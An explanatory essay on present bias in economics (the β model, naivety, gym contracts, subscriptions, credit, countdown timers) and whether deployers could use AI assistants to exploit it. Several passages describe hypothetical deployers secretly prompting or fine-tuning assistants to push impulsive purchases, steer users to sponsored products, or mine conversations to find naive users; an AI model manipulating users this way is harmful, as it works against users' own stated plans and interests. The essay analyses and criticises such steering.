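# How deployers can use AI assistants to exploit users' present bias

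## What present bias is and who controls an assistant

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. It leads people to reverse their own plans, as when they resolve to start saving next month but spend the money when next month comes. Firms have long profited from this, and many now deal with customers through AI assistants, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, recommend products and sometimes complete purchases. A company that offers an assistant can write its instructions or train it further, so the company could secretly have it press users to spend immediately. But people also spend freely for many reasons unrelated to present bias, so the term needs an exact definition before anyone can say that an assistant exploits it.

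### The β model

Most economists write present bias as one extra number in the standard formula for weighing the future. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field, give a formula equivalent to this one:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is utility, the pleasure or displeasure a person experiences in period t, and U_t is the value the person in period t puts on everything from then on. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The factor β applies only once, to everything later than now. There is no present bias when β equals 1, but when β is below 1, the person discounts every later period relative to the present by more than δ alone would.

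Suppose a purchase brings 10 units of enjoyment now and takes away 12 next month, when the buyer has less to spend on other things. If β is 0.7 and δ is 1, so that there is no other discounting, the purchase is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 today, and the buyer takes it. If the same person chooses a month ahead, both the gain and the loss lie in the future, so β reduces both. The purchase is then worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4, and the person refuses it, even though only the date of the choice differs. With these amounts, anyone whose β is below 10/12, about 0.83, will reverse in this way.

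Ordinary impatience does not produce the reversal. A person with no present bias who multiplies value by 0.7 for each month of delay also values the purchase at 1.6 today. A month ahead, they value it at 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12, so they buy in both cases. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out in *Present Bias* that someone who cares just 1 percent more about today than tomorrow, and discounts every day at that rate, would value next year at only 0.99^365, or about 2.6 percent, of today. Nobody discounts the future that heavily, so noticeable impatience over a day or a week is already a sign of present bias.

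### Enjoyment and effort, not payments

The model concerns when people enjoy things and when they exert themselves, not when money changes hands, a point that O'Donoghue and Rabin think newcomers sometimes forget. A shopper who pays by card today usually gives up nothing today, only what the money would have bought later. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore treat a price, in most applications, as forgone future consumption, regardless of when the shopper pays.

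Deferring payment should make a purchase only slightly more tempting to someone with money in the bank, although it can matter a lot to someone short of cash. The delivery date matters more. If the product in the example arrives next week, the buyer's enjoyment is also delayed, so a buyer with a β of 0.7 values it at −1.4 and declines, even with the offer on the screen. The model therefore fits a film, a takeaway meal or an item in a game much better than a sofa. A present-biased person also tends to put off comparing prices or cancelling a service, because these tasks are tedious now and save money later.

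The period people treat as "now" seems to be short. *Present Bias Unconstrained* (Maxted, 2023) cites one estimate that it ends after about two hours and another that nearly all discounting occurs within a week. If the two-hour estimate is right, waiting overnight before buying would move a purchase out of the present, and an offer in the middle of a conversation falls well within it.

### Naive and sophisticated people

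People also differ in whether they foresee their own reversals. Economists describe this with a second number, the β that a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated person expects their true β, while a naive person expects a β of 1, which means no present bias. Most people are probably somewhere in between, and economists call them partially naive.

In the example, a month before the purchase, the naive person expects to refuse and takes no precautions. The sophisticated person foresees the purchase and would give up as much as 1.4 units to have the option blocked. Partial naivety can do as much harm as full naivety. Someone who has a β of 0.7 but expects 0.9 computes 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8, expects to refuse, and is as surprised by the purchase as the fully naive person. Someone who expects 0.8 computes +0.4 and foresees the purchase. Contracts that exploit people's mistaken predictions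 about themselves existed before AI assistants.

In laboratory experiments, people considerably underestimate their own present bias. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either at once or on later dates. Participants wanted 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate. Their predictions of their own choices implied that they understood no more than 24 percent of their present bias. Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, found that participants recognized present bias in others but not in themselves. Their β was 0.82, and they estimated other people's almost correctly at 0.87 but their own at 1.03. Participants were less naive in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, by Cerrone,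 Chakraborty and colleagues (2025). They chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and had predicted 10 percent fewer.

Outside the laboratory, experience seems to correct much of this error. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with customers of a large American payday lender, which makes small, short-term and very expensive loans. In the 2020 draft, the 1,205 borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70 percent on average, and the true rate in the control group was 74 percent. The least experienced quarter underestimated it by 20 percentage points, while the others were right on average. Experts the researchers surveyed had expected an average error of 30 points. Borrowers also valued a reward for staying out of debt about 30 percent more than time-consistent, risk-neutral people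 would have, which suggests they knew they had a problem and wanted help with it.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers learn because the stakes are high and the feedback is clear and frequent. Small, casual purchases through assistants, which people have not used for long, have lower stakes and give less clear and frequent feedback. It would be unsafe to assume that assistant users know themselves as well as experienced payday borrowers do, though nobody in this literature has measured it.

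A firm would also struggle to pick out naive customers from sales records alone. Maxted shows that in his model a naive person and a sophisticated person with different values of β can spend the same amounts. They differ in the gap between their predictions and their behaviour, but O'Donoghue and Rabin note that good data on predictions are hard to find. An assistant may provide such data, since users tell it what they plan to do. A company that keeps the conversations and the purchases together has data on both predictions and behaviour, which researchers have had to run experiments to get.

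### How strong present bias is

Two meta-analyses have pooled experimental estimates of β. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covered 220 estimates from 28 articles that used a single method, in which participants divide a reward between an earlier and a later date while experimenters vary the dates and the return on waiting. The average β was about 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies, regardless of method. The pooled β was 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for consumption.

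The last column of the table applies these averages, and those of some single studies, to the example above. A positive number means the average person would buy today what they would refuse if deciding a month in advance.

| Source | What people weighed | β | Value today of the purchase (10 − 12β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98 | −1.76 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88 | −0.56 |
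| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.938 | −1.26 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Non-monetary rewards | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription tasks | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Fedyk | Real-effort task | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 draft | Payday borrowing | 0.72 | 1.36 |

So whether the average person reverses at all depends on which estimate is used. The money estimates are a questionable guide to shopping for three reasons. First, participants do not consume cash the moment they receive it. Ericson and Laibson quote an argument that Frank Ramsey made in 1928: someone who can borrow and lend at a given interest rate should choose between sums of money by that rate alone, however impatient they are for pleasure. Choices over cash may therefore depend more on people's finances than on their β. Second, even a short delay before an "immediate" payment can affect the results.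 Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias where experimenters paid before the session ended than where they only promised payment by the end of the day. Third, in many experiments only one of a participant's choices, drawn at random, takes effect. Reddinger (2025) compared that practice with a single choice that was certain to take effect, and found much stronger present bias in the latter case.

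Other errors can exaggerate present bias. A payment promised for later is less certain and more trouble to collect, which can make a consistent person look present-biased. Researchers also seem to report low values of β more readily than high ones. When Imai and colleagues corrected for this, β stayed close to 1 for money and moved to between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort, and with one of their methods even the effort estimate could not be distinguished from 1. They say in the 2021 journal version that the correction narrows the gap between money and other rewards. Cheung and colleagues, who had more studies, found no selective reporting for non-monetary rewards, but their estimates of β have risen since their 2021 version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, which had 0.82 for money and 0.66 for everything else. Only 13 of the 81 estimates in that version were for non-monetary rewards.

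Present bias also varies widely between people. In *Task completion without commitment* (2024), 50 of 82 participants were consistent in every test, and 29 of those 50 always did the unpleasant task on the first day they could. On balance, an average β of about 0.75 to 0.9 looks reasonable for things that people enjoy or suffer immediately. A deployer that pushes every user in the same way would influence some of them but have no effect on many others.

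### Whose wish counts

In the example, the buyer values the purchase at 1.6 at the moment of choice but valued it at −1.4 a month earlier. Anyone who calls the sale exploitation has to explain why the earlier judgment should prevail.

O'Donoghue and Rabin would judge the purchase by long-run utility, which sets β to 1 and gives 10 − 12 = −2, a loss. This standard is appealing because it matches how the person sees the choice from any earlier date; the purchase looks good only at the moment of buying. Some earlier writers preferred to consider the person's view from every date and call the person worse off only if all those views agree. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two approaches often reach the same conclusion. They expect long-run utility to prevail as the best single standard, but grant that economists have not agreed on one.

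Critics find the choice arbitrary. In lecture slides, Caliendo quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's complaint that such a standard has the planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". In *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, Whitman and Rizzo (2015) argue that even if inconsistency were irrational, it would not entitle anyone else to pick one of a person's conflicting preferences and call it the true one. In a later exchange, *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, they describe a person as negotiating between a wish to indulge and a wish to wait, with no correct answer fixed in advance. Someone who drops a diet, for example, may have learned that it was harder than it looked. They do allow that repeatedly making and breaking the same plan might show a failure to learn, and they mention addiction as a possible case.

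Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present focus" because "bias" implies that people are making a mistake. They point out that people can choose ice cream for today and kale for tomorrow even though their preferences never change. If resisting the ice cream in front of you is itself painful, eating it today can be the better choice, and so can planning to have none in the house tomorrow.

Some economists try to do without true preferences. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, starts from people's choices but defers to only some of them. He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall judgment only when something, such as a choice, requires it. Thoma (2020) defends a framework of this kind, which Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel, against the objection that it tacitly assumes an inner rational agent. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare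 Economics*, argues that regulators should adopt a presumption in favour of people's choices about their own lives, as long as those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases.

The dispute is serious for a government that wants to ban a product, but it matters less for a company that steers its own customers. Rizzo and Whitman object to outsiders deciding which of a person's conflicting wishes should win. A company that secretly times an offer for when the wish to indulge is strongest is also an outsider taking a side, and it does so for profit. Someone can therefore reject the long-run standard and still object to what the company does. The objection is strongest when the user has stated a plan and asked for help keeping to it, because then nobody has to guess which wish the user endorses.

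### What counts as exploiting present bias

One practical test based on the model is to move the whole offer a month into the future, keep the information the same, and see whether the user still wants it. Suppose someone has told a budgeting assistant that they will buy no games until they have paid off a debt. The company then has the assistant offer them a new game with an instant download. If the user buys it but would have turned down the same offer for next month, the sale depended on present bias.

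A shopping assistant might instead put a sponsored laptop first because the maker pays for the placement, when a cheaper one would serve just as well. A perfectly patient user would lose as much from this as an impatient one, and choosing the laptop a month in advance would not protect either of them. This is covert steering, meaning undisclosed influence that serves the company. It may well be worse for the user than the game, but it works through trust and missing information and does not depend on β. Most experiments on assistants so far measure this kind of steering, toward sponsored or more expensive products, so their results do not show that an assistant can exploit impatience.

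Ordinary persuasion is also different from exploiting present bias. An assistant that openly argues for a better pair of boots gives the user reasons that would apply equally to a purchase next month. It is also fine to help someone spend now when they have thought about it. A user may have planned a holiday since last winter, or need a car repair today to get to work. People can also have good reason to revise a plan when circumstances change. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against attributing behaviour to present bias when it has simpler causes. They think people who smoke more than others mostly differ in their taste for cigarettes, the prices they face or the company they kept when young. Similarly, heavy spending through an assistant is poor evidence of exploitation unless something shows that it went against the user's own plans.

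### Who sets an assistant's behaviour

An assistant's replies depend on several parties. The model provider is the company that trains the underlying AI model, which gives the model its general abilities and habits. The deployer is the company that offers the assistant to users. For example, a bank might put a chat window in its app and rent the model behind it. One company can fill both roles, as when a provider runs its own assistant. The user is the person who types or speaks to the assistant.

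The deployer's simplest tool is the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and the user normally doesn't see. It can set the assistant's tone and which products it mentions, within the provider's limits, and the deployer can change it in minutes. Fine-tuning takes more work. The deployer, or the provider on its behalf, trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its behaviour without any visible instruction. An outsider who obtains the system prompt can read what the deployer asked for, but has to infer the aim of fine-tuning from how the model behaves.

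The deployer also controls many features outside the model that bear on present bias, such as when the assistant sends a message, whether it holds the user's card details, and how many steps separate a suggestion from a purchase. These are part of choice architecture, which is the way someone orders, describes, times and sets defaults for the options that other people face. The user cannot tell from the replies and buttons alone whether an enthusiastic recommendation came from the provider's training or the deployer's instructions.

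## How subscriptions, trials and credit profit from present bias

Long before they had AI assistants, firms that sell subscriptions and loans were choosing when to make an offer, whether to store a customer's card details and how many steps it takes to leave. A firm can profit from present bias with a contract that provides the benefit first, charges for it later and takes effort to get out of. Customers sign because they expect to cancel in time or repay early, and the firm makes its money when they don't.

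### The cancellation that never comes

Suppose a subscriber no longer wants a service, cancelling takes effort worth 8 units, and each further month of staying loses them 3. The monthly fee reduces their later consumption, so someone with a β of 0.7 discounts it even when the charge is only weeks away. Cancelling now feels like −8, while cancelling next month feels like 0.7 × (−3 − 8) = −7.7, so they wait. A naive subscriber is sure they will cancel next month, but then they make the same comparison and wait again. After a year they have lost 36 units to avoid effort worth 8. A time-consistent person would compare a loss of 8 now with a loss of 11 next month and cancel immediately.

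A sophisticated subscriber with the same β knows they may want to wait again next month. A two-month delay would feel like 0.7 × (−6 − 8) = −9.8, which is worse than cancelling today, so this person waits at most one month and loses no more than 3. A little self-knowledge doesn't help much, though, because anyone who expects their future β to be above 8/11 (about 0.727) believes they will cancel next month. A subscriber who has a β of 0.7 but expects 0.73 therefore loses the same 36 as one who expects 1.

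With a β of 0.75, the average for non-monetary rewards in Cheung and colleagues' meta-analysis, waiting feels like −8.25 and the subscriber cancels at once. But the firm can make cancelling harder, for example by requiring a phone call. If that raises the effort above 9, the same subscriber, if naive, postpones indefinitely. At a β of 0.9, the effort would have to exceed 27. Where an assistant handles cancellations, the deployer sets the effort by deciding how many questions and counter-offers come before the assistant cancels the subscription.

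The lack of a deadline also makes it easier to keep putting off cancelling. If the subscriber had to cancel today or stay for twelve months, staying would feel like 0.7 × −36 = −25.2, and even the naive person would cancel. With a subscription that renews every month, the subscriber never faces that choice, because each delay costs only 3.

### Gym contracts

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, tied evidence from health clubs to their 2004 theory of how firms design contracts for customers who are at least partly naive. In the theory, a firm's best prices depend on when the effort and the pleasure come. A gym visit takes effort now and improves health later. Naive customers overestimate how often they will go, so they accept a high flat fee in return for cheap visits, and the firm prices each visit below cost. Credit card spending brings pleasure now and costs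 money later. Naive customers underestimate how much they will use the card, so the firm prices use above cost. With both kinds of product, the firm also back-loads its fees and makes leaving difficult, because customers underestimate the chance that they will still be paying later.

The evidence covers 7,752 members of three clubs in New England between 1997 and 2001. Staff swiped a card at every visit, so the researchers could compare each member's contract with their attendance. Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for a standard membership that renewed until the member cancelled. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and expired at the end of the year, and a pass for ten visits cost $100.

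Gym members who paid over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, or more than $17 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have spent less by paying per visit. On average, members paid roughly $1,400 in total and missed out on about $600 in savings. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month, but the actual figure was 4.17. At 9.5 visits, even the $85 fee comes to less than $9 a visit, so the monthly contract would have made sense if members had gone as often as they expected.

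Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and their cancellation, although they only had to come in or send a written note to cancel. Monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond one year, even though they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time. This is consistent with the example above, since an annual contract ends unless the member acts, while a monthly member can always put off cancelling until next month.

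Much of this could happen without present bias. Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations, and pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings. A sophisticated person might choose a flat fee to make each visit free and so encourage themselves to go. But none of these explains why users predicted more than twice as many visits as they made. DellaVigna and Malmendier consider overconfidence the simplest explanation. People may be overconfident about their future self-control, or only about how efficiently they will get through their other obligations, and the findings fit both. The members who paid the most per visit also took the longest to cancel, which suggests that some people are considerably more overconfident than others.

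### Subscriptions and expiring cards

A subscription billed to a stored card continues until the customer cancels it. But when the card expires or the customer loses it, they usually have to enter the new card's details, so the subscription ends if they do nothing. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these card replacements to measure how many people were paying for services they no longer valued. They had records from a large American payment card network for ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. Their final sample held 635,021 account-service pairs in which the bank had replaced the card 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

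The share of the original subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points in ordinary months and by 8 points a month around a card replacement. People probably hadn't just moved their subscriptions to another card, since spending on groceries and petrol returned to its old level on the replacement cards.

The researchers fitted two models to estimate what the drop implied for firms' revenue. In the first, subscribers cancel an unwanted service only when they are paying attention. The chance of that in a given month averaged 18 percent, ranging from about 4 percent for one service to 50 percent for another. This inattention raised a firm's revenue by an average of 87 percent over what it would earn if subscribers always paid attention. In the second model, subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling burdensome, which raised revenue by 120 percent. In both models, requiring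 subscribers to decide every six months whether to renew would remove nearly half of the extra revenue.

Neither model includes a present-bias parameter (β), and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably more important, though they call their evidence circumstantial. They cite a survey in which nearly 90 percent of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The switching costs that fit the data are also implausibly large for some services. But naive procrastinators would produce the same drop, because they keep paying while planning to cancel next month, then let the subscription lapse when their card stops working.

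Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but thinks we can't tell how bad this is until we know why they don't cancel. The reason also affects what would prevent the harm. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but a procrastinator already knows about the subscription and would benefit more from easier cancellation or a real deadline.

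### Free trials and readers who stay away

A study of existing subscribers also leaves out everyone who anticipated the problem and never signed up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, included these people by running an experiment on 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in the summer of 2018. Each reader was randomly offered a trial of two or four weeks, either free or for €0.99. Unless the reader cancelled, some trials turned into a paid subscription costing €19.99 for the first two months and €34.99 a month after that. The others ended unless the reader chose to continue.

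Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35 percent, whereas charging €0.99 instead of nothing reduced it by only 9 percent. But those who accepted automatic renewal stayed longer, so for several months after the trial, readers who had seen the renewing offer spent 20 to 38 percent more days as subscribers. The readers who accounted for this increase barely used the newspaper's website. After about a year the difference had reversed. Over the trial and the 20 months after it, 23 percent fewer readers in the automatic-renewal groups ever subscribed.

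The researchers used these patterns to estimate how many readers foresee their own inaction. In their model, 35 to 55 percent of readers cancel promptly when they want to. The others have an 81 to 85 percent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they don't want. At 85 percent, the subscription runs for more than five extra months on average. Between 83 and 92 percent of these slow readers know they are slow to cancel, and they accept a trial that renews automatically only if it is worth the risk.

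This is good evidence that customers can defend themselves, but it has limits. Only about 0.28 percent of the readers subscribed during the trial period, so the estimates for everyone else depend heavily on the model. Naive readers were also up to five times as common among people who accepted renewing trials as among readers in general, and the caution of those who stayed away did not protect the people who signed up. The newspaper did not clearly lose money either. Its total revenue per reader remained about 2.5 cents higher with automatic renewal, though by the sixteenth month that difference was no longer statistically significant.

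Trials did little to teach readers what the newspaper was worth, since a four-week trial persuaded only about 0.1 percent of trial users to stay at the full price. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) offers a theory in which a firm chooses a trial's length mainly for its effect on customers' attention, which affects how likely they are to remember to cancel. Miller and colleagues also find the most support for inattention in their data, but grant that customers could put off cancelling because of present bias, with the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that many people foresee their own inertia, but is less informative about whether they foresee their present bias.

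Miller and colleagues also checked whether the newspaper could have singled out naive readers. They predicted each reader's naivety from data collected before the offer and simulated the most profitable way to assign contracts. Predicted naivety was only a weak guide to who should get automatic renewal. However, the newspaper had browsing records, not customers' statements of what they planned to do.

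### Cheap credit with expensive delays

Lenders can exploit naive people even when they borrow for something they will enjoy for years, such as a house. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models a borrower who borrows in period 0 and repays in periods 1 and 2. When the borrower signs, β discounts both repayments equally because both lie in the future. In period 1 it discounts only the second, which a naive borrower doesn't expect.

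Competing lenders respond by putting two repayment schedules in the same contract. One is cheap but requires the borrower to repay everything in period 1. The other lets the borrower delay part of the repayment for a large penalty. The borrower signs up because of the cheap schedule, then switches to the expensive one when period 1 arrives.

For example, suppose that a repayment of x causes hardship worth x²/2, that β is 0.7 and that lenders can raise money at zero interest. The model then gives the following contracts, where value means the amount borrowed minus the hardship of repaying it, as the borrower would judge it when signing.

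| | Sophisticated borrower | Naive borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | 2.00 | 2.43 |
| Expected repayments, periods 1 and 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.56 and 0 |
| Actual repayments, periods 1 and 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.43 |
| Expected value | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Actual value | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The naive borrower expects to repay less than they borrowed, much as a cardholder might expect to collect cash-back and never pay interest. In period 1, a single repayment of 1.56 would cause hardship of 1.21. The delayed schedule feels no worse, at 0.50 + 0.7 × 1.02 = 1.21, so the borrower will switch if the lender makes it even very slightly more attractive. They then repay a total of 2.43 and end up with less value than the sophisticated borrower.

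The naive borrower loses even though competition leaves the lender breaking even with both customers. Lenders compete by offering a larger loan, which the borrower takes because they underestimate its cost. A monopolist would offer the same two repayment schedules but lend less. The size of the borrower's mistake hardly affects the loss. Someone who expects a β of 0.71 signs the same contract as someone who expects 1, and loses just as much. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that small errors in predicting one's own behavior can do great damage once firms design contracts around them. People who underestimate their own self-control lose nothing in this model.

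Actual credit contracts look similar in important respects. At the time of the study, most American credit cards charged no interest if customers repaid the whole balance within about a month, but charged interest on every purchase if they left even $1 unpaid. Many subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit histories, started with low payments that soon rose sharply, and carried penalties for refinancing. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that if borrowers were simply uncertain whether they could repay quickly, lenders would instead sell expensive loans that were cheap to reschedule, much as airlines sell flexible tickets to business travellers. They also find that borrowers who are only a little naive would usually be better off if lenders had to let them defer small amounts for small fees, because slightly mispredicting their repayments would then cost them little.

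Buy now, pay later plans split a purchase into instalments, often without interest if the customer pays on time. Where the provider charges for lateness, the plan also combines a cheap schedule that the customer expects to keep with a more expensive one they may end up on. Heidhues and Kőszegi mention in-store financing, an older practice, alongside credit cards. How well their theory fits instalment plans depends on how large the late fees are and how badly users mispredict their repayments, and we can't determine either from findings about credit cards. Some people also use the plans simply because they are short of cash that week, which isn't evidence about their β.

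In *Present Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing*, Meier and Sprenger (2010) matched people's choices in a paid experiment with their credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have credit card debt and owed significantly more, even after the researchers controlled for income and access to credit. This is a correlation, and choices over money are a less reliable way to measure present bias. The study also doesn't establish whether the borrowers foresaw the consequences of their borrowing.

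The evidence conflicts on whether payday borrowers foresee their future borrowing. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite research by Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman in which most borrowers eventually defaulted, but only after paying a great deal to keep the loan going. Skiba and Tobacman calculate that only borrowers who are partly naive would behave this way. Yet most of the payday borrowers whom Allcott and colleagues questioned were right on average about their future borrowing, and the lender had no control over what the researchers published. Direct questions seem the better test of what people foresee, though a borrower might predict the next loan correctly and still be wrong about how the borrowing will end. An accurate average can also hide individual errors, and in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model even small errors are expensive.

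### Whether long contracts solve the problem

Most of this theory uses models with three periods, each standing for perhaps a day. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, extended it to contracts of any length and found that the harm to naive customers can almost disappear.

The harm is large in a short contract. In one example, a fully naive customer with a β of 0.5 has a total income of 1 to spend over three periods, and gives it to a firm to pay out. The firm offers about 0.30 in the first period, followed by a choice: nothing in the second period and 1.85 in the third, or 0.30 in the second and 0.09 in the third. The customer plans to wait for the 1.85, but when the second period comes, they prefer the money now and take the 0.30. They receive about 0.68 altogether, and the firm keeps 0.32. The firm can promise more than twice the customer's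 income because it knows it will never have to pay that much.

If firms compete, they have to return this profit to customers, and in a longer contract the customer can repeat the same mistake many times. The customer plans to spend very little the next month in exchange for a generous payout at the end, but when that month comes, they spend more and put off the sacrifice for another month. Their spending therefore stays even until the last month, when it falls because they can't postpone the sacrifice any longer.

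The loss is therefore confined to one month, however long the contract runs. With a β of 0.5, no other discounting and utility equal to the square root of spending, as in the example, the customer loses 3.8 percent of the best achievable total in a three-month contract, 1.0 percent in a twelve-month contract and 0.1 percent in a ten-year contract. Sophisticated customers don't benefit in this way, because firms cannot tempt them with a plan they know they will abandon.

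The result requires that the customer deal with only one firm and that the firm know the customer's β. A customer who could borrow elsewhere could get through the lean months and collect the payout that the firm never meant to provide. If the firm doesn't know β, more patient customers could take the contract meant for impatient ones and wait for the payout, so firms protect themselves by offering present-biased customers contracts with too little saving. The result still holds if firms don't know how naive a customer is, or if customers are free to leave.

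The result also holds, in a weaker form, when the firm rather than the customer has the bargaining power. Spending still becomes efficient as the contract lengthens, but the firm keeps the gains, and the customer ends up worse off than if they had refused the contract. So a company that learned each user's β from conversations with an assistant might reduce wasteful spending while taking more money from its users.

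Credit cards fail the first assumption because most people can get more than one. Unwanted subscriptions fit the theory even less well, because leaving one takes effort, and Gottlieb and Zhang find that their result does not hold when the contract concerns effort instead of spending. In that case, a naive person plans to finish all the remaining work in the next period, postpones part of it again when that period arrives, and behaves less patiently than a sophisticated person would. Cancelling a subscription is a small task of this kind, and more time only increases the loss from delay, since a naive subscriber who loses 36 in the first year loses another 36 in the second.

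## How urgency cues change purchases

Shops put pressure on customers at the moment of purchase, often with an urgency cue, a signal, true or false, that an offer will soon end or run out. They add to the pressure by storing payment details, which makes it easier to buy, and by repeating prompts, which makes it more tiresome to refuse. Nearly all the evidence on these techniques comes from ordinary web pages, and much of it has little to do with present bias.

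### Why people hurry

A deadline may prompt a customer to buy in three ways, only the first of which involves present bias. The customer may be impatient to have the product now. They may reasonably infer that the offer will end, in which case a perfectly patient person would hurry too. Or they may have too little time to compare prices or remember that they had planned to save.

In the β model, a deadline has little effect on purchases. The purchase in the earlier example, which brings 10 units of enjoyment now and costs 12 later, is worth 10 − 12β today whether or not there is a deadline. With or without a timer, someone with a β of 0.7 buys and someone with a β of 0.9 declines. A deadline does matter to a present-biased person who wants a product but keeps putting off the chore of ordering it. It helps them carry out their own plan, just as a real deadline would help a subscriber who keeps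 postponing cancellation.

Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If customers are impatient, a cue should work better for a film they can watch tonight than for the same film available next week. If they are inferring something from the cue, it should stop working once they learn that it is false. If they lack time to think, extra time should remove the effect even when the offer and their beliefs about it stay the same. Few studies make any of these comparisons, and most only measure whether a cue raises sales or the wish to buy.

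### Countdown timers

A countdown timer shows the minutes left until a sale ends or the shop empties the customer's cart. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) measured how common timers and similar cues are in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Their program visited 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 shopping websites, added items to the cart and went on to the checkout. They were looking for dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the firm by leading users to choices they would not otherwise make, and found 1,818 of them on 11.1 percent of the sites.

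| Cue | Instances | Websites | Proven false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | 632 | 581 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
| "Ends soon" message with no date | 88 | 84 | Not tested |
| High-demand message | 47 | 43 | Not tested |

The program returned every four hours for five days to catch deceptive timers. The researchers called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer remained after it ran out. By that test, 40 percent of the timers were deceptive.

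Other counts of dark patterns are much higher. The European Commission's 2022 *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* found at least one on 97 percent of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Its researchers worked as mystery shoppers and counted practices such as preselected options and forced registration, while Mathur and colleagues' program read only the text on product, cart and checkout pages. Consumer authorities later checked 399 online shops for fake timers, hidden information and designs that push customers toward more lucrative choices, and found at least one on 148 sites, according to the German Environment Agency.

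Countdown timers may not increase online sales. In *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) combined a meta-analysis with their own experiments and concluded that the positive effects of time limits in physical shops may not carry over to online shopping. Lamberton told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, that the team varied the product and the size of the discount, but a countdown clock never made people more likely to buy, or willing to pay more, than the same promotion without one. Comparing promotions with the same discount matters because a shop that introduces a discount and a timer together can't tell which one increased sales.

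### Expiring discounts

Hmurovic and colleagues think time limits fail online because shoppers recognize them as a sales technique. In one experiment, they offered participants 30 percent off a pizza. Some saw no time limit, some saw a deal for that day only, and some read that the discount was for their birthday. People who saw the time-limited coupon speculated about the restaurant's motives in ways that made the pizza less attractive. They wondered whether the pizza was any good, whether the ingredients were about to expire, or whether the cooks had made too much dough.

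Deadlines were more likely to have a positive effect when the seller gave a reason outside its control, such as a birthday or Christmas. Lamberton says a Christmas sale did slightly better than an arbitrary deadline, but only on the last day. This is some of the best evidence for the inference explanation. A stated reason changes what people believe about a deadline but not how soon they get the pizza, so it should make no difference if impatience alone produced the response.

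Accounts of the study differ on whether time limits put people off buying. The American Marketing Association's *Limited Time Offers Are a Marketing Mainstay but Online Consumers Aren't Interested* (2023) reports that limited offers tend to do worse online than unlimited ones. In their abstract, the researchers say only that the benefits may not appear, and that even a good reason for the deadline doesn't make limited offers consistently better. The abstract's more cautious claim seems safer, but neither account supports the common assumption that time limits reliably increase sales.

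*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (2022), a meta-analysis of 416 effects from 131 studies, reports more favourable results for scarcity in general. It covers stated purchase intentions, which may differ from actual purchases. Time limits worked best for purchases that people take seriously (high-involvement products). If time limits mainly exploited impatience, one would instead expect them to work best for small treats that people can enjoy immediately.

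### Low-stock messages

A message such as "only two left" may also make people think that other customers like the product. It is hard for outsiders to check whether such a message is true. Mathur and colleagues could prove only 17 of the 632 messages false, but they set aside every site where the stock figure stayed the same between visits. Of the 17 sites with these false messages, 16 lowered the figure on a fixed schedule and one generated it at random. Eight of the 17 used ready-made software from other companies.

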